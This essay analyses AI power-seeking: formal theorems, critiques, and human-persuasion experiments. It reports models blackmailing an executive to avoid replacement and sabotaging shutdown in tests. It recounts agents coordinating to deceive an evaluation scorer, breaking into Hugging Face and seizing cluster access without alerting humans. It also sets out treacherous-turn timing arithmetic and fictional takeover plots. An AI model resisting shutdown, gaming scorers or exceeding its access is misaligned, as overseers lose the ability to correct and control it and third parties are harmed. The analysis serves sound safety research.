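Imagine a robot that can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. We know nothing about its goal, so we give each of the four outcomes a random value. Each is equally likely to be the best, so there is a 75% chance that the robot has to stay on to reach the best outcome. If staying on led to 99 outcomes instead of three, the chance would be 99%.

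In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result of this kind. They define the power of a position, or state, s as follows:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over possible goals, of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward an agent could collect from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent is already there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each step's reward counts compared with the step before, and the fraction at the front turns the total into a reward per step. If the values in the robot example are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the robot stays forever in the outcome it picks, the position after shutdown has a power of 0.5 and the position after staying on has a power of 0.75, which is the average of the highest of three such numbers.

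The first theorem shows that if the futures an agent can reach from one position include a relabelled copy of every future it can reach from another, the first position gives it at least as much power for "most" goals. Here, "most" means that if we take any goal and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the position with more options as favour the other. The same is true if we start with a set of beliefs about the goal. A second theorem shows that, if the agent can't reach those futures by any other action, moving towards the larger set is also the best choice for most goals. Shutdown usually leads to a single state that never changes, so for most goals the best policy avoids it.

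These proofs assume an agent that always acts optimally in a world with a finite number of states, and a goal defined by rewards for those states. They also treat every shuffled goal as equally relevant and don't model how training selects one. Turner and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to many agents that don't act optimally, as long as changing their settings could point them at different goals. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár considered only goals that fit an agent's training, and argued that an agent with one of those goals would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Clark points out that their result is also mathematical analysis, not an experiment.

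### A bias of unknown size

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow replies in *Instrumental Divergence* that randomly chosen desires would only bias an agent towards certain choices. The bias might be anything from slight to overwhelming, depending on how the desires are chosen. Gallow finds that such an agent would lean towards keeping its desires and towards choices that leave it more options later. But in a passage Clark quotes, Gallow concludes that "we should not give better than even odds" to choices that promote the agent's survival.

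Tarsney reaches a different conclusion about survival by assuming that a living agent can always do nothing, with the same result as if it had been destroyed. If that is true, survival only adds options. But it is not always true, since a king whose death would end a war may be unable to end it by doing nothing.

Clark also replies that most tasks take time, so an early shutdown makes success less likely whatever the task is. This argument doesn't require imagining that goals are drawn at random. Clark concedes that it shows the direction of the incentive but not its strength, so we can't use it to predict what an agent with several competing motives would do.

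### The pull of near-absolute power

Tarsney tries four definitions of power. On the first, one position gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent do everything the other does and more. An agent with a random goal is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If the extra options improve the agent's prospects for every possible goal, the agent will almost certainly choose that position, and will even accept some risk to reach it.

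Real choices are rarely so simple, because each option usually opens some possibilities and closes others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A "veto" lets the agent rule out one of them and makes the other three equally likely. A "boost" lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. Which of these gives more power depends on what the agent wants:

| Agent | Expected value of the veto | Expected value of the boost |
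|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tarsney uses an example like this to prove that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which of the two an agent with an unknown goal would prefer.

Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty is in the best possible position to achieve any goal. Near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining that much power. A superintelligence with no rivals would be such an agent. In a world with many powerful people and AIs, seeking power is riskier and often means giving up other things, so instrumental convergence is less useful for predicting what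 an agent will do.

An agent that would benefit from total control might still have too much to lose by trying to take it. Suppose total control would give it everything it wants, and a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. If it can expect 90% of what it wants without trying, an attempt makes sense only if its chance of success is above 90%. If it can expect only 20%, a 21% chance is enough. Greater ability raises the chance of success, which is one reason to worry more about a superintelligence than about a weaker system with the same goal.

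An agent can gain power without taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so accommodating that any of them could have whatever toppings they asked for. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on AI risk often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Only the third claim supports a forecast of catastrophe. Thorstad would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about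 other people, fairness and the law.

Thorstad then makes three objections to the use of Turner and colleagues' theorem as support for the third claim.

The theorem is about shutdown, so it could help explain why an AI already trying to disempower humanity would be hard to stop, but not why it would start trying. An AI that strongly wanted to stay on would have a reason to weaken the control of people who could switch it off, but it would not have to attack them. Clark says it could instead obey, make itself indispensable or influence its overseers, and expects it to choose whichever option requires it to give up the least.

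Clark adds that a goal of making people happy would rule out killing them but might not rule out manipulating them. If 1,000 people held the off switch in a world of eight billion, manipulating them would harm only one person in eight million, which the AI would count as a tiny loss. But an AI that expected its overseers to catch its mistakes would have a good reason to leave them alone.

Thorstad's second objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland. Instead of shutting down, the robot enters a place it can never leave, where it can move freely between ten states that all consist of counting sheep. There are now 13 outcomes, ten of them in Dreamland, so the best one lies there 77% of the time. If the counting argument works, developers could make most AIs harmless by offering them a large enough Dreamland. But a sensible AI might treat all the sheep-counting as one dull outcome, in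 which case counting states is a poor guide to what it will do.

The second answer seems right. An AI with goals in the outside world would see little difference between one sheep and the next, but a great deal between a world with a cure for cancer and one without. But anyone who relies on this answer has to say which outcomes the AI's goals distinguish, so they can no longer claim to predict its behaviour without knowing anything about its goals.

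The third objection is that we can't predict how a real agent will behave by shuffling its goals. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could rob, blackmail or murder her, and most ways of shuffling their values would favour one of these crimes. But a decent person helps her across the road because their upbringing made those other values unlikely. Thorstad argues that reasonably good training would likewise make a superintelligence unlikely to value its own survival above human freedom.

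How reassuring this is depends on how good the training is. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AIs will have random goals, but notes that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad's optimism also rests partly on the moral understanding that language models already show. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research into a cure for cancer, and it refused for the right reasons. But a model can answer a moral question correctly and still act differently during a difficult task, so tests of behaviour are better evidence.

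### Blackmail and shutdown tests

In June 2025, Anthropic published the best-known tests of this kind, *Agentic Misalignment*, which placed 16 models from several companies in imaginary offices. In one scenario, a model with control of a company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace it with a system that had different goals. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In further tests, either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goal and the company's alone led some models to act harmfully. Avoiding replacement and protecting a goal are two of the motives that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

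The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect their goals, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Anthropic knew of no real case at the time. The models may also have recognized the scenario as staged and played along. But when Claude Opus 4 stated in its reasoning that it thought the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55% of runs, compared with 6.5% when it stated that it was in a test.

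Palisade Research, a non-profit, tested resistance to shutdown more directly in 2025. It gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 runs when it did.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about whether to prioritize finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown. When they told the models that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Palisade then tried clearer instructions on more models and reported that several, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, still sometimes interfered with the shutdown. These tests don't show that the models valued survival for its own sake, since staying on was also the only way to finish the problems.

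### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without being told to. The first explanation, given in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), was that the models had wanted to cheat on an evaluation. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated at OpenAI's offices. They found that this explanation was broadly right, but that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, not stealing answers.

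The evaluation measured hacking ability. In each task, an agent had to break into a practice program through one particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The test's creators estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of these later took part in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) attributes about 95% of the activity to an internal research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

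Within four hours of starting to communicate, the agents had a way to work out the hidden text for any task without solving it. They had read about the test online and believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had found the text, so they didn't submit it. They spent the next few days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to deceive it, and broke into Hugging Face in the hope of finding clues. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they had found the text, so the break-in didn't raise their scores.

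The agents took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters before its security team began to stop them on 19 July. OpenAI paused some of its training in response. In September, Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reported evidence that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki.

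Some agents kept to certain limits. A few judged what the others were doing unethical and refused to join. One continued with the attack but decided not to use a stolen key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. Another told the group it wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. A second agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first obeyed.

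These were exceptions. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but ethical doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent reasoned that the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part in the attack, so "We should continue." None of the agents alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six cases across all the records where an agent considered it. This is strong evidence against relying on a model's moral understanding to keep it within bounds. Thorstad's paper appeared a month before the incident.

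### A drive for power or a fixation on the task

Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined the attack during its busiest period. Most agents gave several reasons. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
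| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain infrastructure or passwords the group could share | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| To reset the practice program | 25 |
| Because another agent had assigned them the work | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Much of this looks like fixation on a task. Almost every agent wanted something connected with its score. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, explains in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that the agents' training had made them very persistent, even when a task looked impossible. The agent that had organised much of the work on deceiving the scorer seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once its helpers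 found no connection to the practice programs, though an agent that wanted power for its own sake would have had no reason to.

The agents also showed little attachment to their own survival. Several agreed to risky experiments that could end their run and ruin their chance of passing, because the results would help the others. Many believed they would fail anyway, so they may have thought they had little to lose. One with a large budget left decided that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and went ahead. Another, which had proposed a series of these experiments, backed out of its own experiment when it judged the risk to its task too high.

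But an AI fixated on its task can still seek power. Omohundro's robot seeks resources because winning at chess is all it wants. Two-thirds of the agents in the table wanted infrastructure or passwords that the group could share, and OpenAI reports that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued access and information that might be useful to the "collective". Passing a test is about as narrow a goal as an AI could have, yet it led hundreds of agents to seize other people's computers. This is the clearest real example so far of the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts.

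The agents may not have reached it by the reasoning that Omohundro and Bostrom describe. Wijk and colleagues found that many had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something interesting. Habit is another possible explanation. OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the systems around them, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI had also trained some models to work in teams, which may be why the agents so readily accepted assignments from strangers. If training rewards an AI often enough for gaining access, it might come to seek access even when it has no use for it. This would be more worrying than seeking access for a particular task, because it would continue after the task was finished.

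In Thorstad's terms, the incident is good evidence for the second claim, that AI agents will pursue power as well as find it useful, but much weaker evidence for the third. The agents took what seemed relevant to a test, and none is known to have planned to control anything larger. They were also working without many of the usual safeguards. In an evaluation OpenAI built after the incident, models' tendency to break into surrounding systems could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software.

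We don't know whether the agents would have stopped once they had achieved their goal. Most of those on the message board, including the main coordinators of the attack, shut down at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended their runs before they could submit an answer. When Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, at least one agent took this for a temporary fault and decided to wait for access to return.

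## How it might treat people

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had nothing against the company. They wanted information about a test, and its computers looked useful. Many writers expect a superintelligence to treat humanity in the same way, but others describe one that would profit from keeping people alive, one that would obey them, or one that would govern them for their own good. These forecasts differ in what the AI wants and in how much power people still have over it:

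| Conduct | What the AI wants | Balance of power |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, then turns on people | Something that people would try to prevent | People are stronger at first, but the AI is far stronger later |
| Takes a share of what people produce | Goods that it can get most cheaply from people | The AI is stronger but still depends on human work |
| Obeys | To follow instructions and accept correction | The AI may be far more capable, but people keep the final decision |
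| Governs for people's benefit | What is good for people, in its own judgement | The AI is stronger and nobody can overrule it |

### Cooperation until it is strong enough

In his 2014 book, Bostrom coined the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when an AI that cooperated while weak becomes strong enough to win and turns against people.

A scheming AI could behave well for years while developers watched it in a closed environment. Suppose that half of all AIs put through such a trial are hostile, and that friendly ones always pass. If the hostile ones always pass too, an AI that passes still has a 50% chance of being hostile. If one hostile AI in five fails, that chance falls only to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.5), or 44%.

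A hostile AI would also need a reason to wait. Suppose an attack today has a 10% chance of success and an attack in five years has a 95% chance. Waiting is better if the AI has more than about an 11% chance (0.10 ÷ 0.95) of surviving until then with its goal intact. An AI that expects its developers to retrain it next month might do better to act at once, even though people could still stop it. The treacherous turn therefore assumes that the AI has a long-term goal, that the goal survives further training, and that the AI can hide it without slipping up. OpenAI's agents showed little of this patience at Hugging Face.

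Bostrom also described a case without deceit. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy might begin by doing useful work, because that is the best method it knows. When it becomes clever enough, it might find that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain works better. Its goal has not changed, so testing its honesty beforehand would not have revealed the danger.

### Sable

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a story of this kind about an AI called Sable. Its developer runs it overnight on a vast number of chips to work on famous mathematical problems. Sable reasons in a form that people can't read, and decides it would get more of what it wants outside the company's control. Copies of it escape, earn money and find human helpers. Sable still needs people to keep the world's industry running, so it does not attack them openly. Instead it causes a pandemic that makes them depend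 on AI for treatments, and they give AI more and more computing power. Humanity dies after Sable has become far more capable and no longer needs human workers.

The story assumes that the developer fails to notice what Sable is planning, that no other AI is able and willing to stop it, and that laboratory work goes quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares present Sable as an illustration, not a forecast of particular events. They claim to know who would win but not how, just as someone can expect a chess program to win without predicting its moves. This is a fair answer to complaints about details. But it doesn't justify the assumptions, shared by every version of the story, that the AI wants something incompatible with human survival and that nobody stops it before it is strong enough to get it.

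### The race ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, is a more detailed scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. In the "race" ending, which they considered the more likely of the two, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds Agent-4, an AI that runs as hundreds of thousands of copies. Agent-4 wants to continue its research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. It cares about people's wishes roughly as much as most people care about insects' wishes.

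Its successor, Agent-5, could perhaps seize power in late 2027, but people could probably still "pull the plug". So it mostly follows the rules and makes itself indispensable. For two years life improves. New medicines arrive every week, poverty ends, and people who lose their jobs receive a luxurious income. In 2030, the AI that has replaced Agent-5 kills almost everyone because they occupy land it wants for factories and solar panels.

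| Stage of the story | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Training gives Agent-4 the wrong goals | Rewards for success outweigh training in honesty, and nobody can check the result |
| A committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 despite warning signs | The evidence stays ambiguous, and fear of a Chinese rival two months behind outweighs it |
| Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 | An AI can solve the alignment problem that its makers could not |
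| Officials give Agent-5 more and more authority | Its advice is excellent, and the systems that monitor it fail |
| The American and Chinese AIs secretly agree on a joint successor | Rival AIs can make a bargain at people's expense and keep it |
| The successor kills people | Robots can replace human workers, and the AI sees too little value in keeping people alive |

If each stage had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story would have a 0.8⁶ = 26% chance. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, accepts that the details are unlikely. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he recalls giving Agent-4's particular goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. But he considers the takeover "overdetermined" once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything, because the AIs would then have many ways to complete it. On that view, only the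 first four rows of the table are essential, and together they have a 41% chance at the same invented odds.

The dates have changed more than the plot. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, while AI Futures Project gives their median forecasts at publication as 2028 to 2035. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. In April its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the group's forecasts slightly earlier again.

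The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the plot by dropping the assumption that one company dominates. It gives OpenBrain two American competitors that are only a month behind.

### AI against champion debaters

Both Sable and Agent-5 need people's help, so it matters how easily an AI could win it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the best test so far, with four experiments on 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved it.

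| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of an online panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still lost to the AI by 4.1 points.

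The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount it could write. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

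In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also gone after about four and a half months.

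### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Those participants had agreed to a conversation in which someone argued with them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when an AI has to find chances to argue during ordinary use. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

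The open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, while the eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 0.034, about a tenth as much. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects amount to a change of 21 percentage points for the open conversation and 1 point for the hidden persuasion. The 1-point change was too small to distinguish from chance.

The chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users in that group never saw it mentioned, even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. But the lack of openings doesn't fully explain the result, because users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those who gave it few, yet were no more persuaded. Users in the hidden group also rated the chatbot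 as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

### How close this comes to irresistible manipulation

AI can now persuade people better than the best human persuaders in text, but neither experiment found anything like control over people. Of those who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader.

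A superintelligence might be much more persuasive. Velez and colleagues used a deliberately restrained instruction and models not specially trained to persuade, and their users knew they were in a study that might try to influence them. But they also chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, so the hidden effect might be even smaller on a more divisive one. No experiment on present models can show the limit of AI persuasion, which may depend as much on people's attention and stubbornness as on the persuader's skill.

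The takeover stories may not depend on irresistible persuasion. The AI Futures Project says it is not claiming that a superintelligence could convince anyone of anything, and thinks its plot would work even if Agent-5 had only the political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist. In the story, Agent-5 deals with a few officials who consult it for hours every day and already want to believe it is safe. OpenBrain's committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, so one member switching sides would have tied the vote. Neither experiment tested an adviser whom powerful people had trusted for months and whose advice had kept proving right.

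In an interview analysed in *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), the AI scientist Yann LeCun predicts that personal AI assistants will protect people by blocking persuasive AIs, much as spam filters block junk mail. That could work well against a stranger's AI, but it would fail if the assistant were much less capable than the attacker, or if the trusted assistant were itself doing the persuading, as with Agent-5.

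### When taking everything is a bad bargain

An AI with power over people might still prefer not to ruin them. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) makes this case using research on bandits and dictators. Thompson imagines a superintelligent AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc that people own, so it has to choose between buying the zinc and stealing it.

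If governments can still punish the ASI, it buys resources such as zinc from people instead of stealing them, provided that people would lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it. If the ASI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move their production to a rival's territory. A patient ASI then takes only part of their zinc, so that they don't leave.

An ASI without rivals can take whatever it likes. But people who lose everything have little reason to produce more, so theft reduces its future income. Let S be the value of seizing everything in the first year, s the smaller amount it can seize in each later year, and T the amount it would collect every year from a moderate tax. The number δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the ASI values income next year compared with the same income now.

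Value of taxing for ever: T ÷ (1 − δ)

Value of seizing everything: S + δs ÷ (1 − δ)

Taxing is at least as good when δ ≥ (S − T) ÷ (S − s)

Suppose that seizing everything yields 100 in the first year and 10 a year afterwards, while the tax yields 40 a year. The ASI will tax if its discount factor, δ, is at least 60 ÷ 90, or about 0.67. At a δ of 0.9, for example, taxing is worth 400 and seizing everything is worth 190.

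Thompson also considers an ASI that will have only one chance to take anything. People can protect themselves by producing just enough for their own needs, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the ASI is patient enough, it will pay them in advance to produce more.

He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the ASI nor leave, and the ASI is impatient. A machine that can live indefinitely should be patient, so he warns that building AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, could make a powerful one more predatory. But the protection he describes is limited. He points out that the same reasoning would lead a patient slave-owner to provide food, healthcare and education only as far as they increased output.

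### A mind with little to buy

The argument's fourth condition is that the ASI needs what people produce. In the example, its income falls to 10 a year after it seizes everything, because nobody else will mine the zinc. If its robots could produce 60 a year from the same mines, the required δ would be (100 − 40) ÷ (100 − 60) = 1.5. Since δ can't exceed 1, even a perfectly patient ASI would seize everything. People also couldn't bargain by refusing to work if the ASI didn't want their work.

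Thompson replies with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if the ASI is better than people at everything, its time may be worth more in other work, such as designing spacecraft, so it gains by leaving the zinc to them. But the principle only shows that two parties can gain from trade if each keeps its own resources, not that the stronger one gains more by trading than by taking the other's resources. Suppose a person's work is worth $5 a day to the ASI, while the land and energy that keep the person alive would be worth $50 a day to it in other uses. The ASI would gain from trading with the person, but it would gain more by taking the land and energy.

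The case for restraint is therefore strongest before robots can replace human workers. That period could last for years if factories are slow to build and experiments are slow to run. In *AI 2027*, only a few niche industries still trade with the robot economy by late 2029, and the AI kills people the following year. Thompson suggests that if an ASI is indifferent to human resources but harms people as a side effect, people might pay it to do less damage. This would require them to own something it still wanted.

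Even slight concern for people could make a large difference at that stage, because an ASI could spare them by giving up very little. Under Bostrom's compromise, for instance, it would give up only one of all the galaxies it could reach. An ASI with no concern for people would have no reason to give up even that one.

### An assistant that obeys

Developers would prefer not to rely on an ASI's self-interest. One hope is to avoid permanent mistakes by building a corrigible assistant, the kind of AI Carlsmith recommends. If they give it slightly wrong values, they can notice the bad results and change those values, as long as it doesn't resist.

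It is hard to write a willingness to be switched off into a utility function. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues examined an agent with an off switch. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 from finishing its task. If it expects less than 10 from being switched off, it has a reason to disable the switch. If it expects more, it has a reason to press the switch itself or frighten someone into pressing it. Designers could try to make the two values exactly equal, but then the agent would have no reason to keep the switch working or to put one in any new machine it built.

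A corrigible assistant must also avoid steering the people who give it orders. If it can predict how each description of a plan will affect their decision, asking for permission is a weak safeguard unless the assistant also wants them to understand the plan. The persuasion experiments suggest that people would be bad at noticing if it didn't.

How an obedient AI treats people also depends on whom it obeys. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that whoever first builds and controls a sufficiently advanced AI could gain overwhelming power over everyone else. In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain slows down and builds a superintelligence that is loyal to a small committee of executives and officials, who then control humanity's future. The AI Futures Project writes that they "thankfully" use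 their power largely for good.

### A sovereign that knows best

Bostrom used the word "sovereign" for an AI with a broad, open-ended mandate to act in the world on its own judgement. A well-meaning sovereign would refuse to help a tyrant, and it would not need constant instructions from people who could no longer follow its work. But if it was wrong about what is good for people, nobody could overrule it.

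The makers of a superintelligent AI would have to decide what it should value. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed having the AI work this out instead of giving it a list of values. It would determine what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, and it would act where those wishes agreed. In Yudkowsky's example, one of two boxes contains a diamond. Someone who wants the diamond and wrongly believes it is in box A will ask for box A, but in Yudkowsky's sense they want box B.

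The proposal is meant to prevent one generation, or one team of programmers, from imposing its moral errors on the future. If the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and given it their own values, it might have preserved slavery forever, whereas an AI designed to act on what they would have wanted with more knowledge and reflection might have let it end. Yudkowsky also hoped that a method that favoured nobody's present opinions would give people less reason to fight over who built the AI.

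However, people's wishes might not converge even with perfect knowledge. The result might also depend on choices the designers would have to make, such as whether to include animals or future people, and what each person would learn first. Checking the result would be even harder, because if the AI said that a wiser humanity would want something that seems horrifying now, people would have no independent way to tell whether it had made a moral discovery or its program had a fault.

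According to Arbital's entry on the proposal, it is too complicated for the first advanced AI anyone builds but is a possible goal for a second. Developers would begin with a limited, corrigible system and use it to build a sovereign once they knew how to do so safely. The people in charge of the first system would then have to voluntarily give up control of it.

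## Superintelligence that answers or serves without goals of its own

Sovereigns and corrigible assistants both act in the world. Some researchers would rather build a superintelligence that only answers questions, or that does one limited job at a time and then stops. They hope to get superhuman ability without giving the system goals of its own. If they succeed, the usual arguments about power-seeking would be much weaker, because a system without goals has no reason to seek power.

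### Oracles, genies and tools

Bostrom's 2014 book discusses three designs of this kind:

| Design | What it takes in | What it puts out | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | A question | An answer | What to answer and how to word it |
| Genie | A command | A completed task, after which it waits for the next command | How to carry out the command |
| Tool | Data and settings | A result for the user to accept or ignore | Nothing beyond the calculation, since it has no aim that the result should serve |

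Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed the idea of the tool, using Google Maps as his example. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, while an agent would also drive the car. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, so a superintelligence could stop after the calculation.

*Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, points out that these designs would not differ much in what they could eventually achieve. A genie that receives only questions works as an oracle, and an oracle could write the program for a genie. The designs do allow different precautions, because people can cut an oracle off from everything except a screen, whereas a genie needs access to the world to do its work.

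A "stop" command gives a genie's user less protection than it seems to. If finishing the current job has become the genie's final goal, it will ignore the command. Asking the genie to describe the outcome before it acts also gives limited protection, because a genie that misunderstands its user's values won't know which details to mention.

People could get some use even out of an oracle they didn't trust. They could ask it for mathematical proofs and check them mechanically, or check a random sample of its other answers. But a deceptive oracle might answer truthfully when it expected that people could check the answer, and lie otherwise.

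### Whether answering takes a goal

*Superintelligence 15* quotes an old reply from Yudkowsky to people who say an oracle would need no goals. To find a good answer among countless bad ones, a machine has to decide what to investigate and how to use its computing power. Telling someone the time doesn't feel like pursuing a goal, but a person who does it relies on a watch they chose to buy and skills they took years to learn.

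Bostrom adds that a powerful search can produce dangerous results even in a machine with no goals of its own. In one experiment, an automatic search had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without a component that engineers thought essential. The search produced a design that used the circuit board as a radio receiver to pick up signals from nearby computers. A much stronger search for the answer to a hard question might produce a plan that starts by taking over more computers. If the software could carry out its own plans for the search, it would no longer be just a tool.

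Language models weaken Yudkowsky's argument, because they learned to answer a vast range of questions by predicting text, without first being given a goal. But they also learned to simulate characters who have goals, and developers now use reinforcement learning to take them beyond what people have written. So it seems that a system can have broad knowledge without being an agent, but it is less clear that it can make new discoveries without being one.

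### Services that build other services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) proposes thinking of superintelligence as many services, each doing a bounded task, rather than as a single mind. A translation service might draw on more knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry than any person has, but only to translate the text it received.

The collection of services becomes general because some of them build new ones. Suppose a hospital wants software that spots a rare disease in scans. One service asks the doctors what they need, and another proposes a design. Others train and test the system, and another monitors it in use. Each has a budget and a deadline, and none needs to be able to run the hospital.

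AI research also consists of separate tasks, such as designing chips and testing training methods. Drexler expects AI to automate them one by one, which could bring about Good's intelligence explosion without any machine rewriting itself. He concludes that all-purpose agents would "offer no compelling value", because services could do everything useful that these agents could.

The collection of services would have no central goal, but it might still expand. Useful services attract money and computing power, so the collection would gain resources without anyone planning it, much as the world economy does.

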